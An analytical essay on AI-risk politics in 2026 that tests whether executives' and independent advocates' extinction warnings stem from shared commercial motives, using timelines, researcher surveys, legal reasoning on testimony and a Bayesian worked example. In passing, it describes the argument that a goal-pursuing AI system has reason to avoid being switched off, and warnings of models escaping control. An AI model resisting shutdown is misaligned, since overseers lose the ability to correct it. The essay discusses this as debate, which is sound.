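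Plan C would help Anthropic, because the plan depends on safety-minded companies being as far ahead as possible. Anyone who argues for it is therefore helping a frontier lab, whatever their motives. The claim that advocates and company leaders have the same effect is true of these people, but not of those telling Anthropic's researchers to quit.

### Where the demands overlap

Executives and moderate advocates agree on more than they did when most labs were fighting SB 1047. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis now accept outside testing before release. The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters.

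Some of the pressure came from the labs' own staff. The 1,134 people in the industry who signed the letter of July 2026 wanted Washington to create a way to slow AI down, and Amodei seems to have taken the phrase "pacing the frontier" from their campaign. They didn't ask for an immediate halt, so people who wanted to slow AI down at once and people who only wanted the option could both sign. By September, Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* was reporting agreement among three rival executives.

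Amodei has also answered part of Erickson's complaint that he left out liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability", and agrees strongly. But Amodei would keep the present rule, under which a company pays if it was careless. Mowshowitz has argued for strict liability, under which a company would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

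Campaigners who win requirements for audits and evaluators may well help Anthropic, which has already let evaluators in and would presumably like its rivals to have to do the same. The benefit is probably small compared with everything else that decides who wins the AI race, and OpenAI and Meta evidently didn't think SB 53 helped them. But critics are right that the campaigners' interests and Anthropic's overlap here.

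None of the leading executives supports a halt. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That leaves the decision to Anthropic, unless the government gets the power to block models and uses it. Pause activists want the labs to stop first and then make the case for restarting.

Many moderate advocates hesitate over this too, because they worry about regulating too much or in the wrong way. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds that strange in people who think AI could be catastrophic. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Some of these advocates also fear that if AI development stopped, it might never restart. Grace compares them to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Her comparison is a good reply to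 the worry about losing AI's benefits, but not to Amodei's other objection, that authoritarian states might carry on while everyone else stopped.

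## Do the warnings follow the companies' interests?

People who want different laws can still exaggerate a danger for the same selfish reasons, so the claim that they share a motive needs its own test. Altman's motives have to be inferred from behaviour. A company that uses fear to sell its products should behave differently from one that uses it to win a licence, and both should behave differently from people who are simply frightened.

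If the warnings are advertising, most companies that sell AI have a reason to give them, and the warnings should be loudest before a funding round or a share sale. If the aim is regulatory capture, the companies most likely to get a licence should give most of the warnings, mainly while lawmakers are writing rules, and should then support the strict bills that result. If the warnings are sincere, they should come both from people who sell AI and from people who don't, follow events in AI more than events in business, and continue even when they hurt business.

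| | Advertising | Regulatory capture | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who warns** | Most companies with AI to sell | Leading companies that expect to get a licence | People inside and outside the labs |
| **When** | Before funding rounds, launches and share sales | While lawmakers are writing rules | After new evidence about AI, even at a bad time for business |
| **What they do with their money** | Buy more computing power; sell shares while excitement is high | Buy more computing power; lobby for strict rules | Pay for safety research; give up shares or a job; or keep building because they trust their rivals less than themselves |

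Sincere belief is the vaguest of the three explanations. An executive who fears AI might resign or might race ahead with development, so either action is only weak evidence of sincere belief.

The motives can also coexist. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called Amodei's January essay both a "novella-length marketing message" and an impassioned call to action, and didn't think this made Amodei insincere. Many of the steps Anthropic takes to prevent catastrophes also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. So Anthropic can profit from looking careful whether Amodei is frightened, wants a licence or only wants to sell software.

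### Who in the industry warns?

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely published a catalogue of what technology executives had said about human extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and most of their leaders dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had explicitly said AI threatened humanity's existence.

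A few other executives expressed similar concerns. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai told an interviewer that people might someday lose control of the technology they were developing.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such talk was bad for business. Drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Lovely recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

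The catalogue fits poorly with the advertising explanation, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon had at least as much AI to sell as Anthropic did. It also fits poorly with regulatory capture, since all three could easily have paid for a licence. A critic can reply that fear helps only the companies with the best models. A simpler explanation is that people who were already worried about AI started OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas the people who run Amazon and Apple made their careers selling other products.

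By late 2026 the pattern had partly broken down. Bezos was still cheerful, telling workers they should "be so happy" about AI, according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. Huang was still dismissive. But Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the extinction statement when he ran a startup, now heads Microsoft's AI division. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that in September the division published a draft code of conduct for its own models and asked for public comments.

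The bigger change is that the worried founders' companies have become giants. Anthropic is now one of the most valuable companies in the world. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX before a share sale that Gizmodo called the biggest in history. So some leaders of huge technology companies now warn about extinction, mostly because founders who were already worried have got rich since 2024, not because leaders of the older giants changed their minds.

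### Altman and Amodei, 2015 to 2026

The advertising and capture explanations both make predictions about timing, which anyone can check against the companies' public history.

| Date | What they said | What was happening to their companies |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2015 | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, then says AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but there will be great companies first | OpenAI doesn't exist yet |
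| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency; both men sign the extinction statement | Microsoft had invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January; Anthropic had raised $450 million a week before the statement |
| November 2023 | Altman says he doesn't think "we're all going to go extinct" | OpenAI's staff are preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion |
| September 2024 | Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction | OpenAI closes a $6.6 billion round nine days later; SB 1047 is on Newsom's desk |
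| October 2024 | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how well AI could turn out | Amazon puts another $4 billion into Anthropic in November |
| May 2025 | Altman tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | OpenAI is collecting a $40 billion investment; the Trump administration opposes new AI rules |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of civilisation-level damage | Anthropic closes a $30 billion round in February |
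| May 2026 | Altman plays down job losses | OpenAI files confidentially for a listing in June |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for pacing; Altman agrees | Anthropic is two months from its share sale |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes waiting periods; Altman wants limits on superintelligence | Anthropic goes public; OpenAI hasn't chosen a date |

In autumn 2024, Altman and Amodei were both raising billions of dollars, and both published unusually cheerful essays. Altman named only one specific downside of AI, a big change in the job market. Amodei wrote his essay partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. If they thought fear attracted investors, they would probably have emphasized the dangers of AI while they were raising money.

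Amodei's essay of January 2026 fits the advertising explanation much better, since it came out about two weeks before Anthropic finished raising $30 billion. But a match like this is easy to find. Between spring 2023 and early 2026, Anthropic announced a large new investment about every four months. If the announcements had been evenly spaced, and a critic counted any warning within six weeks before or after one as suspicious, a warning published on a random date would look suspicious three times out of four. The cheerful essays are more useful evidence, because the advertising explanation gives no reason to expect them.

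Regulatory capture doesn't explain Altman's record well either. He asked for a licensing agency in 2023, when many senators liked the idea. In September 2024, while his company opposed a bill awaiting Newsom's signature, he published an essay that didn't mention extinction. By May 2025 Washington had turned against regulation, and Altman told the Senate that something close to his own proposal would be disastrous. If he had been trying to capture a regulator, he would presumably have kept asking for one. I think his record looks more like that of a businessman telling each government what it wants to hear. That is self-interested, but it isn't the plot Ng and Andreessen described, and it doesn't fit well with sincere belief.

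Amodei has been more consistent. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Hassabis both said they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). That was eight months before Amodei called for a slowdown in writing. Amodei and Altman were also both worried about AI before they had companies, so neither can have invented the worry for a funding round, though they could still have chosen when to mention it.

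Between late 2023 and 2025, independent advocates' warnings diverged from those of executives. As Altman grew calmer, Hinton grew more worried, and in December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute called for its ban on superintelligence the next month. If executives and advocates warned for the same selfish reasons, their warnings should have risen and fallen together, so this divergence is some of the best evidence against the claim that they share a motive.

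#### What they say in private

If the warnings were advertising, we would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private, where they would have no reason to frighten colleagues. The insiders who have talked about this report the opposite or no difference. Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives played down their fear in the press. In about 2023, an employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that he or she had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was usually genuine.

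Coxon wanted people to take the danger seriously, and Lovely's source was anonymous, so neither is an ideal witness. But they are describing private conversations that dozens of other people took part in, and former employees with a grudge have had years to say that their bosses privately dismissed the risk of extinction.

### One share sale, two opposite explanations

In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, a 7 May episode of his podcast, Newport (2026) offered three reasons why executives had become more reassuring that spring. Anthropic and OpenAI were thinking about going public, so their leaders were meeting bankers, who would have told them to stop frightening customers. Polls had turned against AI, and reporters had become more sceptical of the executives' claims. Newport admitted that this was partly speculation.

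Four months later Amodei published his call for pacing, and other critics attributed it to the same upcoming share sale. Alexander describes cynical commentators who thought such warnings were a conspiracy to boost the companies' stocks. Critics had therefore used a share sale to explain both executives' calmer tone in May and their louder warnings by the autumn.

Different critics offer these two explanations, so they are not necessarily contradicting themselves. But a reader who accepts both can attribute anything an executive says to the company's interests. If a listing encourages calm, Amodei gave his warning despite that incentive, and if it encourages alarm, Altman was reassuring people despite OpenAI's plans for a listing.

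One possible way to reconcile them is that threatening people's jobs makes them hate a company, while talk of extinction only makes the company sound important. Newport's examples were mostly about jobs. Altman had just posted that he wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", and that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. But this explanation would be much more convincing if Newport had predicted in May that talk of extinction was about to get louder. He suggested instead that the alarm might be subsiding.

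His other main example was Huang, who had called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat or of AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs. Huang can't have been responding to a coming share sale, because Nvidia has been on the stock market since 1999. He had also been saying for years that he wasn't worried.

AI company leaders did retreat from their warnings about jobs, though, and the retreat probably followed the companies' interests. In 2023 Altman accused others in the field of pretending that AI would bring only benefits and merely supplement workers, but by 2026 he was describing it as a supplement himself. Early in 2026 Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and he soon explained that he had meant tasks, not jobs. Gizmodo suggests that the companies were losing the argument with the public. More than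 half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and residents were blocking data centres that the companies needed.

Altman's retreat on jobs may be an honest response to a failed prediction. He told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". But OpenAI's public relations staff would also have liked him to say this, so the remark doesn't show whether the company's interests influenced him.

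Newport thinks that the executives who gave the earlier warnings mostly "kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking", rather than following a clever plan. They came from a Californian subculture that had discussed superintelligence for years, and ChatGPT seemed to prove the subculture right. This is a kind of sincere belief, although Newport thinks it is false. He grants that the warnings helped to attract investment, and says that Anthropic's value reached a trillion dollars after it presented its Mythos model as a threat to the world's computer security. (A model that is very good at hacking is probably also very good at programming, so investors had a reason to invest even without the warning.)

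If Newport is right about the bankers, it's hard to see the September essay as a sales pitch. Lawyers also tend to tell executives to say very little before a share sale, because regulators can treat public statements as illegal promotion of the shares. Anthropic's prospectus, which bankers and lawyers helped to write, was much calmer than Amodei's essays, so the pressure Newport describes probably existed, and Amodei published the essay despite it.

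#### Keeping the staff

The three explanations all leave out Anthropic's own researchers, who were most obviously putting pressure on Amodei that week. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published on 14 September, notes that several chief executives "suddenly" began calling for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher resigned. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

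Senior people also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. Its 1,171 signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

A lab can't easily replace its best researchers. A chief executive who had called Coxon a crank would have risked losing more of them, so Amodei and Altman each had a selfish reason to agree that the danger was serious. This motive explains the timing better than the share sale does, and it explains why rival executives spoke up within days of each other. They could still have been sincere. The motive can't explain why PauseAI warns about AI, since PauseAI has no researchers to keep.

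### Asking to slow down while buying computers

Critics often say executives who were really afraid would stop buying computing power. Anthropic's computing commitments are about six times the cash it had when it filed to go public. Cowen cites the accelerating race for computing as a sign that the executives care more about winning than safety.

They may well, but all three explanations predict this spending. A company that used fear as advertising would buy more computers to serve the customers it attracted. A company that hoped for a licence would need computers to use it. Amodei says he thinks AI is safer if a careful company stays in front, and Anthropic has to keep buying computers to do that. Pacing as he defines it doesn't require a lab to stop training, and a lab also needs computers to run finished models.

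The spending would count against the sincerity of a leader who claimed to expect and want governments to halt training soon, because the contracts only make sense if AI keeps growing for years. But Amodei has never claimed to want a halt.

How a lab divides its computing power would reveal more than how much it buys. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend, over the next four years, a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team in charge had never received close to that share, and by then OpenAI had dissolved the team. The advertising explanation would predict this, because OpenAI got good publicity from the promise and gave up very little for it. If every lab published the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, people could make the same comparison for Amodei.

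Large contracts also make it harder for a company to afford a slowdown later. Even if Amodei would gladly accept a two-year slowdown today, in 2028 Anthropic will still owe money for computers it ordered on the assumption of rapid growth, and its chief executive will have a stronger reason to decide that the danger has passed.

Executives' personal finances offer less clear evidence so far. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold very few shares in the offering, which doesn't look like an attempt to profit from fear. But insiders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing, so spring 2027 will be a better test. If the founders sell heavily just after a frightening essay, the advertising explanation will look much stronger.

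### What researchers outside the labs think

If AI companies had created the worry about extinction for profit, researchers at companies should be more worried than researchers at universities. Surveys can test this prediction, but the two largest use such different questions that people cite them for opposite conclusions.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of a survey the group has run since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 edition, the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean.

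In 2024, 72% of the respondents, who were mostly academics, wanted research on AI safety to have more priority, according to Alexander. Over half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. This may not be a real increase on 2023, when the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on which of several slightly different questions about extinction AI Impacts asked. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it keeps using all the versions because it has found that answers are sensitive to small changes in the question.

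Critics have objected to both the question and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader replied that only 15% of the people invited had taken part, and that researchers who weren't worried might not have opened the survey. The reader acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken some steps to reduce this bias.

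People who choose to take part can be very different from everyone else. The study that quotes the 2023 figures put a similar question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before the event started. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. Answering a survey invitation involves less self-selection than attending such an event, but it still involves some.

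The other large survey found much less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, with the rest in industry or government. In response to an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% mentioned existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use and 7% jobs. Just 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

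These results don't contradict the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fraud, which is happening already. The 3% also leaves out closely related answers. Another 4% wrote about keeping AI under human control, 2% about superintelligent or sentient AI, and 1% about people losing their power to it. An answer could fall under several headings, so the total is at most about 10%. That's a minority, but about as large as the group whose main worry was malicious use.

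The same survey gives the best comparison between industry and academia. Karanam read and sorted the answers for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and reports that about the same share of researchers in each named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. More of them named hype as their main worry, 7% against 4% elsewhere.

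This is the opposite of what you would expect if companies taught their researchers to spread fear, and it is ordinary for an industry. People who work for chemical companies probably also think the public worries too much about chemicals. The comparison between AI researchers inside and outside industry is imperfect, because most firms that employ AI researchers aren't frontier labs, and people who fear AI may avoid jobs in industry. But it supports Alexander's claim that experts without company ties are just as worried. It also suggests that he overstates how pressing the worry was for most of them in 2024.

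Opinion may have changed a lot since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Most researchers don't own part of a frontier lab, so it is hard to explain this result by self-interest. But "slowing or stopping" covers both Amodei, who wants to keep training at a slower pace, and PauseAI, which wants him to stop.

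## What a speaker's motive can and cannot show

Suppose someone leaked an email in which an AI executive admitted to warning about extinction only to raise money. The executive would lose credibility, but the leak would not change how dangerous AI is.

An *ad hominem* argument attacks a person instead of the person's claim. The related *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is true. APA Blog's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry asked whether people wanted to follow the Nazis, but the policy's origin had no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

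Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. Someone who takes their beliefs from a magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, has no good reason to hold them, but about half of them will be true. To conclude from its source that a belief is false, you would need to know that the source is usually wrong, and few sources are. Good motives don't prove that a belief is true either. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control although it costs her donations. She deserves credit for courage, but she could still be wrong about guns. Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, could likewise be wrong about AI.

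### When a speaker asks for trust

Questions about motive are sometimes fair. Walton (2012) writes in *Personal attack in argumentation* that an ad hominem argument is not always a fallacy, because a speaker's character and motives can be relevant to the issue. Character and motives matter most when the speaker asks people to take something on trust.

When Amodei wrote that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but milder, had happened at Anthropic, outsiders had only his word because they couldn't look at the company's records. They also depend on a lab's word when it reports that a new model passed private safety tests. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the executives had to gain, which is a sensible question about claims that outsiders can't check.

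Medical research shows how much a sponsor's interest can affect a study's conclusions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference would have been hard to spot from any single study. The drug companies' studies made their products look better, which suggests that an AI lab's reassuring test results need at least as much checking as its frightening ones.

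Unlike testimony, an argument has steps that other people can examine. One common argument for worrying about AI is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. If this argument is wrong, a critic can say which step fails, and knowing how many books Yudkowsky has sold doesn't help the critic find that step.

Most people can't check every step, though. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can judge it and *exoteric* if outsiders can too. The claim that current training methods reliably give a model the aims its developers intended is esoteric, so a non-expert has to trust somebody about it. But a non-expert can still watch how the experts answer each other. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages to, this is some evidence that the first has greater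 expertise, though a polished debater can give the same impression.

Some claims that only experts can judge now can be checked by anyone later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Goldman thinks a record of such predictions may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. The 12 months Amodei gave for his warning about a swarm taking over the internet end in September 2027, and outsiders will be much better placed to judge the warning then.

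Pointing to a speaker's motive is also a good answer to a popular argument that appeals to trust but sounds like evidence. Sanders told voters that the very people building AI admit it could threaten humanity. The reasoning is that these people know the most, so what they believe is probably true. Klement shows that this kind of argument can be fairly answered with a better explanation of the belief. If executives would say such things for money anyway, their statements are weak support for Sanders. The answer removes that support without showing that Sanders is wrong, and it applies only to speakers who have the motive.

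### An attack that fits any answer

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) describe an argument about acid rain between Bob and Wilma. Wilma thinks people exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. His point is fair, especially if she hadn't mentioned it. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have accused her of contributing to it. She is open to attack whatever she says, which Krabbe and Walton call the Houtlosser Dilemma.

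AI executives are in Wilma's position. If Altman says AI is dangerous, critics say he is hyping his product or call him a hypocrite for continuing to build it. If he says it is safe, they can compare him to a tobacco executive. Each charge may be fair, but a critic who has one ready for either answer can't learn anything from Altman's answer.

Krabbe and Walton's solution is that the attack shifts the burden of proof to the speaker, who can still meet it. Wilma could point to an independent agency that had reached the same conclusion. Amodei could let outsiders repeat Anthropic's tests and publish what they find, even if it is unfavorable to him.

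*Poisoning the well* means declaring someone so biased that nothing they say could count. Walton (2006) analyses it in *Poisoning the Well* as a tactic for silencing an opponent. Calling all talk of AI risk a "psy op" comes close to this, because any further warning then looks like part of the operation.

The claim that executives and advocates are one camp makes this worse, since it attributes an executive's motive to people who don't have it. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published essays from two sides of the debate. Soares argued that the threat was real. Marx (2026) took the sceptical side in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose headline ended "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Soares wants to shut Big AI down, so its profits are no reason to doubt him, but readers can still come to suspect him of the same motive. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias,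 and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognises that it is irrelevant.

### Is an executive's warning against his interest?

People usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that it is true. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

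According to Petty, Fleming and colleagues, research has consistently found that people trust a source more when it takes an unexpected position, such as one against its own interest. An executive therefore gains trust by appearing to speak against the company's interest, whether or not the warning actually harms the company.

Critics who think warnings about AI help sell it deny that a sales motive shows the warnings are false. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks could be real but argues that talking about them can still be advertising.

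Serazio counts Coxon's warning as part of the same pitch, "intentional or not". That might be true of its effect, but whether a statement is against interest depends on what the speaker stands to gain or lose. Coxon had no Anthropic shares left, and the ban he suggested would hurt his remaining stake in OpenAI, so his warning is much closer to a statement against interest than Amodei's.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are a poor example of an admission against the speaker's own interest, since the law required them. Ortutay adds that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which makes the warnings a reason to invest.

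#### The cocaine in the suitcases

A criminal case shows how to treat a statement that is partly against the speaker's interest. Police stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted that he was transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Harris's admission made his statement more believable only where it incriminated him, and that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Blaming Williamson might have got Harris a lighter sentence.

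The same division applies to Amodei's essays. His statement that AI companies, including his own, might lose control of what they build could plausibly drive away Anthropic's customers or bring tougher regulation. His argument that AI is safer with a careful company in the lead would help Anthropic, so readers who believe the warning still have to judge that argument on its merits.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, trusted Harris even less. With the cocaine in his car, he had little hope of denying anything and little to lose by confessing, and his confession was too closely tied to blaming Williamson to be trusted. Her point also applies to the warnings of September 2026. Coxon's thread and the attack on Hugging Face were widely known by the time Amodei published his essay, so denying the danger might have hurt him more than admitting it.

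### Two warnings, four answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a reader separates the two groups. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger (the *prior probability*), then hears warnings from an executive and an outside expert. The executive has reasons to warn whether or not the danger is real, and would have an 80% chance of warning if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. The outside expert would have a 60% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't.

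Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely worlds, and AI is dangerous in 100 of them. The executive warns in 80 of those 100, and the expert also warns in 48 of the 80 (60%). AI is safe in the other 900 worlds. The executive warns in 540 of those, and the expert also warns in 108 of the 540 (20%). A reader who hears both warnings must be in one of 156 worlds, and AI is dangerous in 48 of them, or about 31%.

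Using odds makes this calculation quicker. The executive's warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 4/3, times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. For the expert's warning, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3. If the two are independent witnesses, the reader multiplies the ratios and gets 4. The odds of danger were 1 to 9, so they become 4 to 9, which is again a probability of about 31%.

| How the reader counts the warnings | Combined ratio | Chance of serious danger |
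|---|---|---|
| Two independent witnesses, each with their own ratio | 4/3 × 3 = 4 | 31% |
| Two independent witnesses, both with the executive's ratio | 4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9 | 16% |
| One executive voice | 4/3 | 13% |
| The expert's warning, to which the executive's adds nothing | 3 | 25% |

A reader who counts both speakers' warnings as a single warning from an executive ends up at 13%, barely above the starting point. That reader disregards most of the expert's warning, which was the better evidence, because an executive said the same thing.

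A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake and trust Altman as much as Hinton. That would give the executive the same ratio as the expert, making the combined ratio 9 and the chance of danger 50%. Advocates who want to be judged separately from the executives can't also count the executives' signatures as those of independent experts.

The example assumes that executives often find it useful to warn. If warnings usually cost them money, they would rarely give false ones. Suppose an executive would warn with a probability of 0.3 if the danger is real and only 0.05 if it isn't. His warning alone would then raise the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 40%, compared with only 13% in the original example. The weight of an executive's warning therefore depends heavily on whether it is against his interest.

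A reader who completely distrusts an executive thinks the executive is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real. The ratio is then 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 10%. The warning should lower that estimate only if the reader thinks executives are more likely to warn when AI is safe. Executives would then be usually misleading sources, which Klement considers rare.

### Witnesses who share a source

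The executive's warning can raise the probability when it is the only one a reader has heard, yet add nothing to the expert's, which explains the 25% in the table. Suppose the executive always repeats the expert's warning, and tosses a coin to decide whether to warn when the expert says nothing. If the danger is real, the expert warns 60% of the time and the coin adds half of the remaining 40%, so the executive warns 80% of the time. If the danger isn't real, the expert warns 20% of the time and the coin adds half of the remaining 80%, so the executive warns 60% of the time. These are the same probabilities as before. But once the expert has warned, the executive is certain to warn whether the danger is real or not, so a reader who has heard the expert learns nothing more from the executive.

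Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. His simplest example is a guru with slavish followers. If a thousand followers would believe the guru whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same is true if they agree with him 80% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong.

If a hundred volunteers joined PauseAI after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would have found the book just as convincing if its argument were wrong, a reader should count the book as one piece of evidence and the volunteers' agreement as no additional evidence. Many advocates share sources in a similar way. They may be completely sincere and have no financial interest in AI, and a critic can question the independence of their views without accusing them of dishonesty.

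People who share a source can still judge it for themselves. Goldman allows that someone adds evidence if they hear another person's reasons, look hard for flaws and would have rejected bad reasons. Amodei did this in his 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, so the worry he kept was partly his own. Hinton and Bengio drew on their own research but have probably influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses who never met.

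The philosopher Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. In some cases, an expert's followers might add evidence. If a hundred good engineers had each compared Hinton with LeCun and chosen to follow Hinton, their choice would be some evidence of Hinton's judgement. But we would have to know how they chose, and any who had just followed their friends wouldn't count.

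The example also shows what a critic must prove to claim that an expert merely repeats the industry. Someone who only repeats an executive can't be better than the executive at telling real dangers from false ones. The expert in the example is much better at it, so the expert must be doing more than repeating. To count Hinton and Altman as one voice, a critic would need evidence that Hinton warns when the companies do, whatever the facts about AI. In fact, Hinton grew more worried while Altman grew calmer.

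### What changes when readers separate the groups

Readers who judge speakers by their incentives will be skeptical of different people about different things. Amodei's unsupported statements about Anthropic's models deserve strong skepticism, whether alarming or comforting. So do Huang's reassurances, since Nvidia needs labs to keep buying chips. Bengio's statements deserve less skepticism. Paid campaigners have some reason to exaggerate, and Goldman points out that a whole research community, which could include AI safety researchers, may overstate its findings to attract funding, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

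Almost everyone who knows much about frontier AI has some stake in it. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether people are helpless when every expert may be biased, a position he suggests they are often in. He also distinguishes lacking a good reason to trust someone from having a good reason to distrust them. Most readers, for example, know nothing about a typical PauseAI volunteer's honesty, but that is no reason to assume the volunteer is lying.

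If everyone has some bias, agreement is stronger evidence when the biases differ. When Amodei and Yudkowsky agree that AI is dangerous, Anthropic's profits can't explain why they agree, though their shared history might. A test result reproduced by both METR and a team chosen by LeCun would be stronger evidence still, because the two groups would probably make different mistakes.

Separating the groups also changes which policies look suspect. When Amodei asks for a coordinated slowdown that protects the labs' commercial advantage, readers have good reason to look closely at who would benefit. The same suspicion doesn't apply to a treaty that would stop Anthropic from training its next model, though the treaty could still be a terrible idea, for instance if it were impossible to enforce. An audit requirement that Encode and Anthropic both support needs a closer reading than the treaty does,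 even though Encode has no shares to protect. A bill that deserves this suspicion may still turn out to be good.

Motive matters most in choosing who oversees the labs, because the public can't check what overseers see. As Karpf's comparison with bank supervisors suggests, neither an honest executive nor an evaluator invited by the lab is well placed to say no to a release. Campaigners, unlike lab staff, are independent of the labs, but a pause activist who inspected a model would also have a motive to find it dangerous. Inspectors with legal access, secure public funding and no lab shares would be better placed than any of these people. Rules would also need to stop them from taking a job at a lab soon after inspecting it, and other experts would need to be able to check their findings.

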